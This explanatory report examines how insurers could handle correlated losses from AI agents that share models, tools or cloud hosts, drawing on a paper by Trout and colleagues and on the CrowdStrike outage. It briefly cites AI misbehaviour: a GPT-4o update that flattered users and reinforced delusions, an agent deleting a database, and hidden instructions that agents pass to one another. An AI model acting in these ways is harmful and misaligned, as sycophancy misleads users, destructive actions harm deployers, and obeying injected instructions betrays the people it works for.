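| A shared model, or a faulty update to it | In 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter its users and reinforce some users' delusions | OpenAI reversed the update a week later; many developers also keep a backup model from another provider |
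| One attack that works on every copy | Hidden instructions that agents pass on to one another | Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, but none has caused a major loss |
| A shared tool | A flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce agents could have leaked customer data | Security researchers found most known flaws before attackers used them widely |
| A shared cloud host | Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of cloud services | The large cloud companies have a good record of staying online |
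| Agents reacting to one another | Microsoft's Bing Chat read users' posts about its "evil" replies, which made such replies easier to provoke | No such loop has lasted long or caused a catastrophe |

Switching to another model doesn't remove all of these risks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that 20 of 30 prominent agents support the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. A flaw in the protocol could affect agents that run on different models. Claims can also rise together without any technical fault, for example if a court makes all deployers liable for a kind of harm they didn't have to pay for before.

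### Where the 80% figure comes from

Trout and colleagues warn that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. They cite a market report from the investment firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), which gives Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, or 88% in total.

These percentages are estimated shares of what businesses spend on access to language models, not shares of deployments. Menlo surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies in November 2025, weighted their answers by the size of their applications, and compared the results with published financial figures where it could. The estimate covers query-answering models as well as agents, and Tully and colleagues classed only 16% of large companies' deployments as true agents. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, which has the largest share in its estimate.

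The figure may also be out of date. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts business spending on AI at $177 billion, more than four times the whole market a year earlier, and shares can change a lot in a market growing that fast.

Evidence about agents also shows concentration. Most of the 30 agents in the index rely mainly on OpenAI's, Anthropic's or Google's models. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports an August survey in which 162 businesses named their main platform for running agents. Of these, 110 (68%) named a platform from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Only 18 (11%) named Anthropic's, far below its share of spending in Menlo's estimate, so an insurer can't assume that one measure of concentration will match another.

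On Menlo's figures, a fault at one provider would affect at most 40% of the market rather than the full 88%, and probably less, because each provider offers several models that fail in different ways. Many businesses also use more than one provider. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* cites data on about 1,000 companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so roughly 40% or more must have used both. A second provider is most useful in an outage, because software can detect that a model has stopped responding and switch to another. It helps less if the model keeps running but approves the wrong refunds, because the software then has no signal to switch.

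### Do agents turn a shared fault into losses faster?

Query-answering models have the same concentrated market as agents, but people read a model's bad answers at different times, and some notice the mistake or never act on it. Agents can all act on the same fault within minutes.

Suppose 5,000 shops use the same model for refunds. At 9 a.m. the provider releases an update that makes the model misread 30-day refund windows as 90 days. The provider withdraws the update at 1 p.m. Each shop receives five late refund requests an hour, averaging $60 each. If agents handle them, the shops wrongly pay 100,000 refunds, or $6 million. Now suppose clerks handle the requests, working from the model's drafts. If they have dealt with only a quarter of the requests by 1 p.m. and catch half of the errors, the shops lose $750,000. The clerks can still correct the remaining drafts.

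The argument that one fault could cause losses for many policyholders is based on how the systems work rather than on insurance claims, but some evidence supports it. The agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, and OpenAI took a week to reverse its GPT-4o update. A fault that lasted that long in a widely used agent could do a great deal of damage. Knight Capital's 45 minutes of unwanted trading also show how large the losses from automated software can grow before people stop it, although only one company's system was at fault.

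However, Trout and colleagues, who have good reason to look for such losses, report no major loss from a fault shared by many agents. They consider accumulation risk low or manageable for now because most deployments are narrow, but they expect this to change quickly. Agents that share a model also differ in their tools and permissions, so a fault that makes one company's agent delete a database may do no damage at a company whose agent has read-only access.

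Slow harm can be as large as fast harm. A shop will probably notice an empty database the same day, but a chatbot could give slightly wrong tax advice for a year before anyone complains, and thousands of people might then claim. Agents clearly leave less time to correct a fault, but it is still unknown whether they also increase the total loss when many policyholders share that fault.

### Why selling more policies doesn't help

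An insurer normally makes its results more predictable by selling more policies. Xu and colleagues show why this stops working when policyholders can suffer a common failure. Suppose that in any year there is a probability *q* of a common failure that affects every policyholder. The mean loss per policy is Esys in a year with a common failure and Eid in a year without one. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches:

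*q*(1 − *q*)(Esys − Eid)²

As an insurer sells more policies, individual bad luck averages out, but the difference between a year with a common failure and a year without one does not. That difference adds to the variance of the average loss per policy, which measures how widely the average spreads around its mean, and the amount it adds doesn't depend on the number of policies.

Suppose *q* is 1%, Esys is $100,000 and Eid is $800. The mean loss is 0.99 × $800 + 0.01 × $100,000, or $1,792 per policy. The standard deviation approaches √(0.01 × 0.99) × $99,200, or about $9,870, which is more than five times the mean.

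For comparison, the table assumes that the $800 comes from a 2% chance of an independent $40,000 loss, and that a common failure costs every policyholder exactly $100,000.

| Policies sold | Standard deviation of the average loss, independent losses only | With a 1% chance of a common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5,600 | $11,330 |
| 100 | $560 | $9,886 |
| 10,000 | $56 | $9,870 |

An insurer with 10,000 of these policies that charged exactly the mean loss would collect $17.9 million a year. In a year with a shared failure, it would owe $1 billion, or about 56 years of premiums, and it would need nearly all of that money in advance. If investors wanted an 8% annual return for providing it, the insurer would have to add almost $7,900 to each $1,792 premium.

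The insurer can reduce the problem by choosing customers that use different providers. If it divided the policies equally among three providers whose failures were independent, each failure would cost it $333 million instead of $1 billion, and the standard deviation would fall to about $5,700. A flaw in a tool that all three groups of customers used would remove this benefit. An insurer therefore needs to know which models, hosts and tools its customers have in common, but Trout and colleagues write that nobody systematically tracks this.

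The formula doesn't give a value for *q*, and nobody has enough experience with agents to estimate it well. If *q* were 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean loss would fall to about $900, but the insurer would still owe $1 billion in the bad year.

### The CrowdStrike outage

The nearest precedent is an ordinary software failure. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers had already crashed, and staff had to repair them by hand.

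Trout and colleagues cite estimates that the outage cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. Parametrix, which models technology outages for insurers, estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or roughly $0.5 billion to $1.1 billion, because large companies had high deductibles and policy limits that were low relative to their losses. Insurers survived the outage easily partly because their customers bore most of the loss.

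A faulty update to an agent could spread in the same way, and withdrawing it would not recover payments or restore files. The fault might also take longer to discover than a crashed computer, because an agent that pays the wrong refunds appears to be working normally. However, the damage would depend on what each customer had let the agent do, whereas CrowdStrike's update did much the same thing to every computer it crashed.

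Providers can limit this kind of loss by releasing updates in stages. If a provider gave a faulty update to 1% of its customers and found the problem before releasing it to the rest, the insurer in the example would have about 100 claims instead of 10,000 and owe $10 million instead of $1 billion. Staged releases only help with faults that appear quickly. They would not stop an attack on a weakness that had been in every copy for months.

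### Limits, exclusions and reinsurance

Insurers currently control accumulation mostly with low limits and exclusions. If the insurer in the example sets a limit of $20,000 per policy that applies only to common failures, its bill in the bad year falls from $1 billion to $200 million, and the standard deviation falls from $9,870 to about $1,910. Ordinary losses remain fully covered, but each policyholder bears $80,000 after a common failure.

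Trout and colleagues go further and recommend that insurers exclude losses from upstream failures, such as an outage or a defect in the provider's model. This protects the insurer but leaves the deployer without cover for the faults it can least control. The provider's contract probably caps what the deployer can recover at a year's fees, so the deployer could bear almost the whole loss.

The exclusion is also hard to apply without good records. If an agent refunds $1,800 for a $180 coffee machine, the insurer has to decide whether the wrong amount came from the model or from the shop's own software. Trout and colleagues suggest that a claims handler could run the same prompt on the model without the shop's software, then check the standing instructions, any data used for extra training, and the documents the agent retrieved. This requires a full log of the task. The handler would also need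 to run the prompt more than once, because a model can answer it differently each time. The provider may have withdrawn the model by the time of the claim. Few claims would justify this much work, but without the records an insurer could not enforce the exclusion even on a large claim.

Reinsurance works well for hurricanes, because a reinsurer that covers Florida can also cover Japan, and one storm won't hit both. A fault in an AI model can cause losses wherever the model is used, and a reinsurer that supports 20 insurers in different countries may find that all 20 have customers on the same model. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to make insurers report their exposure to AI, which would at least reveal this shared exposure before a loss.

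### Who would pay for the largest losses?

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than $50 billion, and almost none for larger ones. They judge that losses in the low tens of billions would strain private insurers but not exceed what they can pay. They justify the $50 billion threshold mainly by comparison with past disasters. The CrowdStrike outage cost less than that, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in today's money and the COVID-19 pandemic cost about $20 trillion.

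The paper calls the figure a rule of thumb and doesn't calculate it from insurers' capital. The figure also refers to the total loss, of which insurers may pay only a small part. A mostly uninsured $60 billion outage could cost insurers less than a fully insured $20 billion accident. The figure is therefore a reasonable guide to when governments should start planning, but it is a poor measure of what insurers can afford.

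Catastrophe bonds could raise some extra money. Investors earn high interest, but if a specified catastrophe happens, they lose some or all of their money, and the insurer uses it to pay claims. Investors pay in the full amount at the start, so the insurer doesn't have to worry that they will be unable to pay. But this makes the bonds expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market. Investors in an AI bond would also know far less about the risk than the AI companies do, so they would probably demand even higher interest.

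After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers. An industry body inspects their plants, and operators with good results pay lower premiums. Trout and colleagues propose something similar for the companies that develop the most advanced models. Each company would have a reason to monitor the others because it would help pay for their accidents. However, there are few such companies. If five paid in $2 billion each, a single $10 billion accident would empty the fund, and a weakness common to all five companies' models could cause several accidents at once. A mutual may therefore be more useful for preventing losses than for covering them.

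Only a government could cover much of a loss in the hundreds of billions of dollars. For nuclear accidents in the United States, the Price-Anderson Act has ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million and the nuclear industry collectively pay about the next $13 billion, and the government deals with anything more. Trout and colleagues think a similar backstop for AI would encourage private insurers to offer more cover. It could also prevent a repeat of what happened after September 2001, when insurers withdrew terrorism cover and construction projects stopped because their loans required that cover.

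The main objection to a backstop is that it weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a provider could spend $300 million a year on testing to cut the annual chance of an $80 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The testing would prevent an average of $400 million in losses a year, which is more than it costs. But if the government pays everything above $50 billion, the testing saves the provider and its insurers only $250 million a year, so they have a financial reason to skip it. Trout and colleagues describe the American terrorism backstop as a straight subsidy and acknowledge evidence that it has created this kind of moral hazard.

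They reply that the government will probably have to help after a disaster anyway, so companies already benefit from a backstop without paying for it. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so even without a backstop, a provider worth $30 billion would have little financial reason to prevent the last $50 billion of an $80 billion loss. A formal scheme would at least let the government charge for the backstop and set conditions. In the example, cutting the annual fee by $150 million for providers that did the testing would make up for the lost incentive, provided the government could tell which providers had done it.
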